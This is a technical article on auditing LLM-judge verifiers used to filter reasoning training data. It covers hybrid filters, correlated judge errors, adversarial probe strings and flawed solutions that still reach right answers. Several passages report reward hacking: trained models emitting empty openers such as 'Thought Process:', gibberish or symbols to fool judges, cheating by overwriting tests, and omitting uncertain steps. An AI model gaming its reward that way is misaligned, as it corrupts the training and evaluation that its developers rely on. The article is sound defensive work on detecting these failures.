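Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses are correct. The matcher accepts 516 correct responses and 5 wrong ones. The judge then reviews the rest with the precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.59 that Huang and colleagues measured for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

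| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher accepts | 516 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Matcher rejects | 84 | 395 | 82.5% |
| Judge accepts from the rejected | 50 | 13 | 21% |
| Hybrid accepts in total | 566 | 18 | 3.1% |

The second stage adds about 10% more correct responses and more than triples the number of wrong ones. The false discovery rate rises from 1.0% to 3.1%, and ε from 1.3% to 4.5%. With General-Verifier's precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.86, the hybrid would accept 588 correct responses and 13 wrong ones, for a false discovery rate of 2.2%.

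Improving the matcher makes the judge's additions less reliable. If the matcher accepted 558 of the 600 correct responses, only 42 correct responses would remain for the judge, along with the same 395 wrong ones. The DeepSeek judge would then add about 25 correct responses and still 13 wrong ones, so its precision would fall from 79% to 65% even though its error rates stayed the same.

The second stage raises the false discovery rate much more on hard problems. If only 50 of the 1,000 responses are correct and the error rates stay the same, the matcher accepts 43 correct responses and 12 wrong ones. The judge adds about 4 correct responses and 31 wrong ones, raising the false discovery rate from 22% to 48%. A developer could use the second stage only on problems with a reasonable pass rate, but this would not help with problems whose correct answers the matcher always rejects. Fixing the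 matcher or checking the judge's acceptances by hand is better for those problems.

### The hybrids that Huang and colleagues measured

Huang and colleagues also ran complete hybrids on responses from the same model. Each cell gives the false discovery rate followed by the recall.

| Dataset | Math-Verify alone | With the DeepSeek judge (7 billion) | With General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.1%, 95.1% | 0.4%, 97.7% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
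| DeepscaleR | 0.5%, 93.5% | 1.6%, 97.4% | 0.6%, 98.7% |
| ORZ-Math | 0.3%, 95.3% | 0.9%, 98.7% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 1.2%, 87.7% | 2.4%, 91.9% | 2.0%, 97.6% |

The false discovery rate rose in every case but stayed below the illustration's 3.1%. Skywork-OR1 comes closest to the illustration. Judging by the make-up of the rejected pool, roughly 64% of the Skywork-OR1 responses were correct, compared with roughly 87% for MATH. When a model is usually right, there are fewer wrong responses for the judge to accept.

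Huang and colleagues summarise the hybrids' precision as above 98%, but eight of the ten they tested fell below that on Skywork-OR1. With the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge, which they used in their main training experiments, the false discovery rate there rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

The matcher also helps the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge had a recall of 72% to 78% on its own, because it sometimes rejected answers that plainly matched the reference. The combined recall was 90% to 98% when the judge ran after Math-Verify.

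Developers who care more about precision can instead accept a response only if both verifiers accept it. Li, Li and colleagues recommend doing this with a lenient general model first, then a stricter trained verifier to check what passes. Requiring both to accept lowers both ε and t. However, a second check against the same reference answer won't catch errors caused by a wrong reference.

### Votes from several judges

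Judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, so requiring several judges to agree removes fewer wrong responses than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two judges that each accept 10% of wrong responses would both accept only 1% of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli recorded where each model was wrong and calculated φ, the correlation between the errors of each pair. The average was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is then

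n_eff = k / [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The denominator is the same design effect that applies to several labels on one problem. With this average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent judges of the same accuracy, the majority vote was right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and on 29 of these (9.1%) they were all wrong. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%.

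Mixing judges from different developers helped little, because their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of judges from the same developer. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first lowered the panel's effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped.

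Ambiguous items, on which people also disagree, could explain only some of the shared errors. The nine judges were still worth just 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, and 1.99 votes on a separate test with fixed right answers, in which they chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat weaker correlation in ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 votes. Neither study tested judges that compare final answers with a reference, so the correlation for a training filter could be higher or lower.

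For two judges with the same false-positive rate, the chance that both accept a wrong response is

ε_both = ε² + φ · ε(1 − ε)

where φ is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong responses. With ε = 0.10 and φ = 0.39, the result is 4.5% instead of 1%. If each judge also has a recall of 0.9 and the same correlation applies to correct responses, the table shows the effect on a pool where 5% of responses are correct.

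| Filter | Recall | ε | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Two judges must agree, independent errors | 81% | 1% | 81% |
| Two judges must agree, φ = 0.39 | 85% | 4.5% | 50% |

The second judge is still useful, but a developer who assumed the two judges' errors were independent would expect a training set with 19% wrong responses and get one with 50%.

Agreement between judges also can't replace human labels in an audit, because the judges' errors are correlated. If a second judge supplied the labels in this example, it would approve about 45% of the wrong responses that the first judge let through, and the audit would count them as correct. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal the errors they all share, including any caused by a wrong reference answer.

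Disagreement among the judges still helps show where human labels are most needed. Of the 280 errors Kohli's panel made by majority vote, 251 were on items where at least one judge dissented. A developer can stratify the audit by whether the judges agree and label more of the items they disagree on. The unanimous items need some labels too, because their error rate can't be estimated from the judges' votes.

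## Adversarial probes: testing a judge with responses that contain no solution

A hand-labelled sample shows how a judge treats the responses that a model writes now, but it shows little about responses that the model seldom writes, such as blank ones, because it will contain few or none of them. Developers can test these cases with probes, which pair a real problem and its reference answer with a response that can't be correct. Every probe the judge accepts is an error, so probes need few human labels.

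### Ten strings without an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* with ten fixed strings. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that would normally introduce a solution, with nothing after them: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

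Each string served as the response to 18,252 questions from five benchmarks. These were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), MATH (5,000 problems), past papers of the AIME mathematics contest (933), a multi-subject collection (6,000) and a set of open-ended questions called NaturalReasoning (5,000). Each judge received the question, the string and the reference answer. General-purpose models were instructed to answer only "YES" or "NO", and to answer "NO" if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

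| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.6% | 95.1% (blank space, AIME) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9% | 92.0% (blank space, AIME) |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% ("Solution", AIME) |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% ("Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K) |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% ("Thought process:", multi-subject) |
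| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% ("Solution", MATH) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% (blank space, MATH) |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% ("Thought process:", AIME) |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% ("Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K) |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% (blank space, NaturalReasoning) |
| Master-RM, 32 billion | 0.8% | 5.4% ("Respuesta", NaturalReasoning) |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 0.1% | 2.9% (colon, NaturalReasoning) |

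Omni-Judge and Multi-sub RM, like General-Verifier, are trained verifiers. The two Master-RMs are Zhao and colleagues' own repaired judges.

A judge that has a low false-positive rate on one string or one kind of problem may have a high rate on others. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME problems but "Solution" for only 0.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet's false-positive rate averaged 0.7% on the multi-subject questions and 28.2% on AIME, while o1 did worst on the easiest mathematics, with 17.6% on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME. Accuracy on normal responses is also a poor guide. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agreed closely with human labels on them (κ = 0.88) but still accepted responses that contained no solution.

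All these judges date from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, repeats the rates and reports no retest on newer frontier models, so a developer who uses a current model as a judge has to run the probes on it.

### Why a judge accepts an empty response

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models accepted fewer of the strings than the 32B and 72B models, which fits this explanation.

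A further test by Zhao and colleagues supports the explanation that judges accept these responses because they try to solve the question themselves. When the prompt left out the question, the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. However, a judge may need the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent. For example, 45 and π/4 are the same angle only if the first is in degrees and the second in radians.

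Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably lower the false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts. This lowered the overall rate of the 72-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Because they made both changes at once, the effect of each is unknown.

### The training run that exposed the flaw

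Zhao and colleagues came across the problem during a failed reinforcement-learning run. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge supplying the reward. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

After training, the model answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct, so the run would have looked very successful to a developer who saw only the judge's verdicts.

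### Retraining a judge on truncated responses

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 responses with verdicts, the data behind Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of its questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it "NO". None of these sentences matched the ten test strings. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples to make the Master-RMs.

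The seven-billion-parameter version accepted none of the strings on the three mathematics benchmarks, and it agreed with human labels on normal responses about as well as Multi-sub RM did (κ of 0.90 against 0.91). But most of the drop in the average false-positive rate came before the truncated responses were added. The untrained base model averaged 12.6%, while Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and prompt as the final version but was trained without the truncated responses, averaged 1.1%. Adding those responses lowered the average to 0.1% and the highest single rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. A difference in prompts may explain some of the earlier drop.

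Gupta and Joshi point out that the retrained judges have been tested only offline, not yet against a model that earns reward by finding new weaknesses.

### Thirteen kinds of wrong answer

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of inputs on 471 problems from the DeepscaleR set. They defined 13 pattern types and, for each problem, drew one example of each type at random. Some had no meaningful content, such as a lone symbol or 1,000 random characters. Others were claims of correctness, either a single word ("Correct") or a vague explanation without any mathematics. The rest included commands addressed to the judge, fake system messages, and verdicts hidden in web-page markup or unusual characters.

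| Judge | Lone symbol | Random characters | Vague explanation | Average of all 13 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5 billion | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 22.7% | 1.1% | 42.9% | 8.6% |
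| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Models specialised in mathematics did worse than general ones of the same size. Training a judge could also make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning the small DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts, keeping those that agreed with GPT-4o. It became more accurate on ordinary responses, but its average false-positive rate on the patterns rose from 12.3% to 18.8%. Its training answers all came from a strong reasoning model, so it had probably seen few blank or garbled ones.

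One of its written checks shows how such an error can arise. The reference answer was 0.3, and the response was a single opening brace. The judge read the brace as the set {0.3}, reasoned that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, and accepted the response.

#### Why the verdict-only judges resisted

The two xVerify models, which write no reasoning, accepted almost none of the adversarial responses. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A judge that writes no reasoning has no intermediate text that a misleading input could steer, and training on yes-or-no labels alone may teach a model to ignore surface features unrelated to correctness.

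The first explanation can't be sufficient, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also had to answer with one word, and the Llama and large Qwen models still accepted most of the strings. The second fits better, because Multi-sub RM and the Master-RMs, which were trained on one-word verdicts, also had low false-positive rates. General-Verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier were also trained to verify answers, but they write out their reasoning, and both were easy to fool. Training on direct verdicts therefore seems to work better than either verification training or a one-word format alone. Confirming this would require training the same model both ways, which neither study did.

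#### The same judge at 1.2% and 66.8%

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 appears in both studies, with very different results. The probe strings differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap, since both sets include bare punctuation. The prompts may explain more of it. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues gave untrained judges a prompt that omits the question and tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers. If they used the same prompt for the probes, we would expect a low rate for mathematics, based on Zhao and colleagues' own test without the question. A probe rate therefore applies to a judge used with a particular prompt, and developers should run probes with the exact prompt and settings of the filter.

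### A probe suite for a filter

Five types of probe cover the main weaknesses. Developers can build all of them from the problem set and the model's own responses.

| Probe | How to build it | What an acceptance points to |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | A blank, or one punctuation mark | The judge doesn't check that there is an answer, so failed extractions could pass too |
| Opening sentence only | The first sentence of one of the model's responses | The judge credits the look of a solution, or compares the reference with its own solution |
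| Restated question | The problem text, copied or reworded | The judge treats overlap with the question as evidence of an answer |
| Near-miss answer | A correct response with the final answer changed, such as 13 for 12 or a lost minus sign | The judge compares loosely, or trusts the argument over the final answer |
| Correct answer to another problem | A correct response to a problem with a different reference answer | The judge rates the quality of the argument and neglects the reference |

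The last probe also tests whether the judge would reveal a software bug that attaches responses to the wrong problems. A model will rarely answer the wrong problem, but such a bug would produce thousands of these cases.

Some probes are correct by accident. An opening sentence may already give the answer, a multiple-choice question contains the correct option, and a near miss can fall within the accepted rounding. A script can discard probes that contain the reference answer, except for near misses, whose reasoning may still include the original answer. A person should then read the probes that the judge accepted before counting them as the judge's errors.

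A second run can narrow down the cause of a failure. If the judge accepts opening sentences with the question in the prompt but rejects them without it, it was probably solving the problem itself. If it accepts a near miss inside a full response but rejects the same answer on its own, the accompanying argument caused the error.

The suite also needs correct responses, because a judge that rejects everything would pass all five tests. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in its family, accepted fewer of Zhao and colleagues' strings than any of the larger ones, but its judgments of normal responses barely agreed with human labels (κ = 0.10).

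With 300 problems, the suite takes 1,500 calls to the judge. If the judge accepts none of the 300 probes of one type, the rule of three bounds its acceptance rate for that type at about 1%. Developers should report each type separately, because an average could hide one very high rate like General-Verifier's. Automated searches have found other inputs that fool judges, including judges retrained against inputs found earlier, so a low acceptance rate applies only to the patterns in the suite.

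In a hybrid verifier, the matcher offers no protection against empty responses, because its rejections go to the judge.

### From probe rate to natural rate

A judge that accepts 90% of opening sentences doesn't have a false-positive rate of 90%. The probe rate applies only to responses that show the pattern, and the model may seldom write one. If f is the share of wrong responses that show the pattern, a the probe rate, and ε₀ the judge's false-positive rate on all other wrong responses, then

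ε = f·a + (1 − f)·ε₀

The table uses a = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.02 and a recall of 0.9 (invented figures).

| Share of wrong responses with the pattern (f) | ε | Precision at α = 0.4 | Precision at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 96.8% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96.6% | 69.4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 95.4% | 62.2% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 84.7% | 30.5% |

Using the probe rate of 0.9 as ε in the precision formula would give a precision of 40% for the easier pool. If the pattern makes up 0.1% of wrong responses, the true precision is 96.6%.

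Finding the natural rate takes a search of the filter's log. A script can flag every accepted response that has no final answer, consists of one sentence or mostly repeats the question. Suppose it finds 30 responses without an answer among 4,000 accepted ones, or 0.75%. Raters then check 300 of the other 3,970 and find six errors, or 2%. The false discovery rate of the whole set is

0.0075 + 0.9925 × 0.02 ≈ 2.7%

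Deleting the 30 responses lowers the rate to 2%. If the raters' sample had instead come from all 4,000 responses, it would already represent the pattern, so adding the 0.75% would count those errors twice.

Running the same search over rejected responses shows whether the probes were realistic. If the judge accepted 90% of the probes but only two of the 40 responses in the pool that lacked an answer, the 90% rate doesn't apply to the model's own responses.

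Near misses are harder to count, because a script can't distinguish a wrong answer from an equivalent one in another form. Raters have to check a sample of the responses that the judge accepts but an answer matcher would reject.

### When the pattern can spread

The damage is limited in a single filtering pass because the model wrote all the responses before the judge saw any, so it could not adapt to the judge. The search also shows how many bad responses got through. Removing exact duplicates helps too, since it reduces fifty copies of "Thought process:" for one problem to one.

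Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning are riskier because each round can make the pattern more common. In the harder pool above, with f at 0.1%, the judge accepts about 6.5% of all responses but 90% of those with the pattern, so the pattern grows from about 0.1% of the pool to 1.3% of the kept set. A model that reproduced the kept set exactly would write the pattern about 14 times as often in the next round. Correct responses also become more common, because the judge accepts 90% of those too. But a model can learn an opening line much more easily than it can learn to solve hard problems, so the pattern may grow faster. Developers can prevent this by searching the kept set for the pattern and deleting matches before each round of fine-tuning.

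Reinforcement learning usually has no such pause. The model receives its reward within the training loop, and each accepted response immediately becomes more likely. According to Gupta and Joshi, the harm depends on how often the model initially produces the trigger, multiplied by how much more reward the trigger earns than other responses. They cite an experiment in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that took over within about 170 steps.

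Huang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a judge behind an answer matcher, and the outcome depended on the judge. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the reward rose sharply from about step 450 while GPT-4o's assessment of the model got worse. The model had learned to output single symbols or long strings of gibberish. With the three-billion-parameter xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment at every checkpoint up to step 550. The untrained DeepSeek judge had accepted 23.6% of lone symbols in the probe test, but the model in training never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't strong enough to find it, so the same judge might fail with a stronger model.

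Rejection sampling can also make a model more likely to cheat in later training. Gupta and Joshi describe six models fine-tuned on data in which only 1.2% of examples showed cheating on a test that the model could overwrite. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. A developer who plans only one filtering pass can delete the matches and keep the judge. If further rounds or reinforcement learning will follow, it is safer to repair or replace the judge first and then repeat the search on each new batch, because new patterns can appear in later batches.

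## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

The error rates so far count a response as correct if its final answer is right. But fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole response, including any false steps. Even if every accepted answer is right, the training set can contain many bad arguments.

### How a flawed solution reaches the right answer

Guesses are more likely to be right when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its responses to four-option questions, always reaching the right answer, and guesses in the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, so lucky guesses make up 22.5% of all responses, and only 31% of the accepted responses are sound. If the questions were open-ended and a guess were right 1% of the time, 92% of the accepted responses would be sound.

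Two errors can also cancel out. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, give an example from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. A man waters his cactus plants every 9 days and feeds them every 60, and last did both on a Tuesday. The task is to find the weekday when he will next do both. Minerva took the least common multiple as 90 instead of 180, which would give Monday, but a second mistake led it to the right answer, Sunday.

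Other errors don't affect the answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a response in which a model needed only the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. In another response, a model wrote that it would derive a formula and simplify it, then gave the right answer without doing either.

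A model can also fit its reasoning to an answer it already has, either because it memorised the problem or because the developers put the reference answer in the prompt to get a solution to a hard problem. It can then write steps that lead to that answer even when the logic is invalid. A correct final answer is not evidence of sound reasoning in these cases, because the model could have copied it.

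### The flaw rate depends on the definition

The flaw rate is the share of responses with a right answer whose reasoning is wrong. Lewkowycz and Wang call this the "false-positive rate", which adds a third meaning to the two described earlier.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, show how much the rate depends on what counts as a flaw. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. The flaw rate falls as the definition narrows, as the table shows.

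| What counts as a flaw | Solutions | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any false step | 24 | 15.6% |
| Excluding errors that the solution repaired or made while exploring | 16 | 10.4% |
| Also excluding errors in supplementary claims | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only failures of the argument for the answer | 2 | 1.3% |

Studies differ in what they count as flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues' annotators counted missing steps as flaws, but they could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, and they accepted solutions in which mistakes were later corrected. Yeadon and colleagues counted harmless and corrected errors as flaws, but not steps that merely lacked justification. The two studies' flaw rates are therefore not comparable.

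Developers have to define a flawed solution before labelling, or each rater will apply a different definition. To avoid committing to a single definition, they can have raters record whether the final answer is right and, separately, the first false or missing step and its role in the solution. They can then calculate the flaw rate under several definitions from one set of labels.

Even with written rules, raters agree less about reasoning than about answers. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first false one.

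### Minerva's solutions in 2022

Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions by the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. They estimated these flaw rates:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The paper describes the 100 problems as random, but the model solved only 27.6% of MATH problems on a single attempt. Twenty random problems at the hardest level would have produced too few right answers to support these rates. The percentages fit 20 right answers per level, with 0, 2, 0, 3 and 6 flawed solutions.

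On that reading, the 8% average comes from 11 flawed solutions. It is lower than 11 in 100 because Lewkowycz and colleagues weighted each difficulty level by how often the model was right. The Wilson interval for 6 in 20 at the hardest level runs from 15% to 52%, so the study supports a rise in false positives with difficulty but not a precise rate at that level.

They also looked at right answers that the model rarely produced. They drew 256 responses per problem and found 270 problems where exactly one response had the right answer and the majority vote was wrong. They read 25 of these responses:

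| Finding | Responses |
|---|---|
| Sound | 11 |
| Right approach, steps not explained | 4 |
| Right approach, minor mistake | 4 |
| Wrong approach | 4 |
| Flawed, on a problem that required reading a diagram's code | 2 |

The paper puts the flaw rate at roughly 30%, but the last three rows total 10 of 25, or 40% (interval 23% to 59%). If skipped steps count as flaws, the rate is 56%. One of the paper's examples of "steps not explained" also contains a false step. It treats arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 as arcsin 0.9 and makes the same mistake with the difference, but the product of the two sines is still correct.

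A filter would accept all 25 of these responses, each as the only training example for its problem.

### What flawed solutions do to the filter's error rates

If the verifier accepts flawed and sound solutions with right answers equally often, precision for whole solutions is

π_solution = π × (1 − flaw rate)

The table applies Minerva's average flaw rate of 8% to the earlier pool where 40% of answers were right, and its 30% rate at the hardest level to the pool where 5% were right. As before, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

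| | 40% of answers right | 5% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses | 3,900 | 925 |
| With a wrong answer | 300 | 475 |
| With a right answer and flawed reasoning | 288 | 135 |
| False discovery rate, answers only | 7.7% | 51.4% |
| False discovery rate, whole solutions | 15.1% | 65.9% |
| ε, answers only | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| ε, whole solutions | 9.3% | 6.3% |

For whole solutions, ε differs between the pools even though the verifier is the same. The wrong responses now include flawed solutions with right answers, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time, and the pools contain different shares of these flawed solutions. A developer therefore can't reuse this ε for a new pool, even if the answer matcher stays the same.

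### Flawed solutions under repeated sampling

Wang and colleagues studied three general Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with up to 256 responses per problem. The problems were 100 from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Annotators read the solutions that the sampling methods selected and marked a solution with a correct answer as flawed if it contained a reasoning jump or a logical, calculation or conceptual error. Logical errors were the most common.

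Flaw rates rose with problem difficulty. On AIME, the general models had higher flaw rates than the math models, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Drawing more responses and selecting the best with a reward model or a search method did not eliminate the flaws.

The effect was larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N responses has the right answer. Under automatic scoring on AIME, pass@N was far higher than the accuracy of the single response chosen by a reward model. The gap was smaller when annotators excluded flawed solutions. Rejection sampling similarly adds a problem to the training set if at least one response is accepted. Problems solved only through extra sampling are therefore likely to have more flawed solutions than the rest.

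The paper gives exact rates for only one comparison, between two 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers had a flaw rate of 25.9%, compared with 16.0% for the standard version. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the answer may have raised the rate. But the percentages correspond to 7 flawed solutions in 27 and 4 in 25, so the difference could easily be chance.

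They also examined 69 correct answers from a model that reasons at length before writing a final solution. In two of them, the final solution contained an error that the preceding reasoning did not. A developer who trains on the final solutions alone would keep the error and discard the correct version.

### CoT-Pass@K

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure. CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a right answer and sound reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). If D of G sampled responses meet both conditions, then

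CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula with all the right answers in place of D. If 5 of 100 responses have the right answer but only one is sound, pass@10 is 42% and CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. The original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K as K increased. But the trained model stayed ahead up to K = 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025 when measured by CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct. This suggests that many of the original model's successes at high K were lucky.

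The result depends on an eight-billion-parameter judge that read each solution three times. Wen and colleagues calculate that requiring three passes reduces false acceptances exponentially, but this assumes the verdicts are independent. One model reading the same text three times will probably repeat many of its mistakes, as even different models did in Kohli's panel.

People checked some of the judge's verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge. The check it describes most clearly covered problems where a few solutions reached the right answer but the judge rejected the reasoning in all of them. That can reveal sound solutions that the judge rejected, but not flawed ones that it passed. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept more errors from stronger models, so part of the trained model's lead could come from errors that are harder to spot. Wen and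 colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no error.

### Ways to audit the reasoning

#### Reading by hand

A person who reads every line can find every kind of flaw described above, but it takes a long time. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step labels for difficult mathematics, took more than 500 hours of expert work, including three rounds of review. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model first drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning reaches right answers. Four annotators then checked 680 responses against the list and could add new types.

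Readers can miss subtle errors, especially if they know the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues mention this as a weakness of their labels. Readers also can't tell from the written text how the model found its answer, but this matters less for training data, because the model trains on that text.

#### Using a judge

A judge can read far more solutions, but the share it flags can differ greatly from the share that are flawed. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight judges, from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Without the reference answer, the judges on average flagged about 52% of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers and 34.5% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were flawed, a judge with these average rates would flag about 362, so taking its verdicts at face value would give a flaw rate of 36% instead of 10%. The judges differed widely, and Fable 5 flagged only 4% of sound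 solutions.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that many models, when used as judges, treat trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction as errors. A judge that checks only the written steps can also miss real faults. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its steps that came before the first error, it learned to leave out the steps it was unsure of.

Giving the judge the reference answer doesn't seem to help it find flaws behind right answers. In Yeadon and colleagues' test, the share of these flaws that judges caught changed by −8 percentage points (95% interval −20 to +3) when they had the reference. The researchers also tested wrong references by telling seven judges that the wrong answers in flawed solutions were correct. The judges flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these solutions than they had with no reference, and Fable 5's flag rate fell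 from 83% to 19%.

This could easily happen in a real filter, because 16 of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely had wrong or defective reference answers. If a response repeats such an answer, a judge shown the same reference would probably approve the response's reasoning. As with human raters, it is safer for the judge to assess the reasoning before seeing the reference.

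#### Regenerating the answer

Another approach is to delete the final answer from a response, along with any earlier statement of it, and ask a second model to finish the solution from the remaining text. If the second model often reaches a different answer, the reasoning probably doesn't support the original one. This should expose missing work, such as when a response states a formula without deriving it.

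It would miss the cube-root error, because 3.318 and 3.847 lead to the same whole number, and it could reproduce the cactus answer by following both mistakes. A strong second model may also solve the problem itself and fill in gaps in the reasoning. To detect this, the developer can give that model the problem without the reasoning and see how often it reaches the same answer. None of the studies above tested this method, so a developer should first try it on solutions that people have labelled.

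### Whether flawed solutions can still be useful

Discarding every flawed solution may remove useful training data. In Yeadon and colleagues' sample, 22 of the 24 flawed solutions had an error that did not undermine the argument for the answer. Eight of those errors were repaired or exploratory, and a developer may want the model to learn to recover from mistakes.

Filtering on answers alone can also improve the reasoning in the training set. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. The same logic applies to a filter. In the four-option example, the filter raised the share of sound responses from 10% to 31%, although most of the responses it kept were still guesswork.

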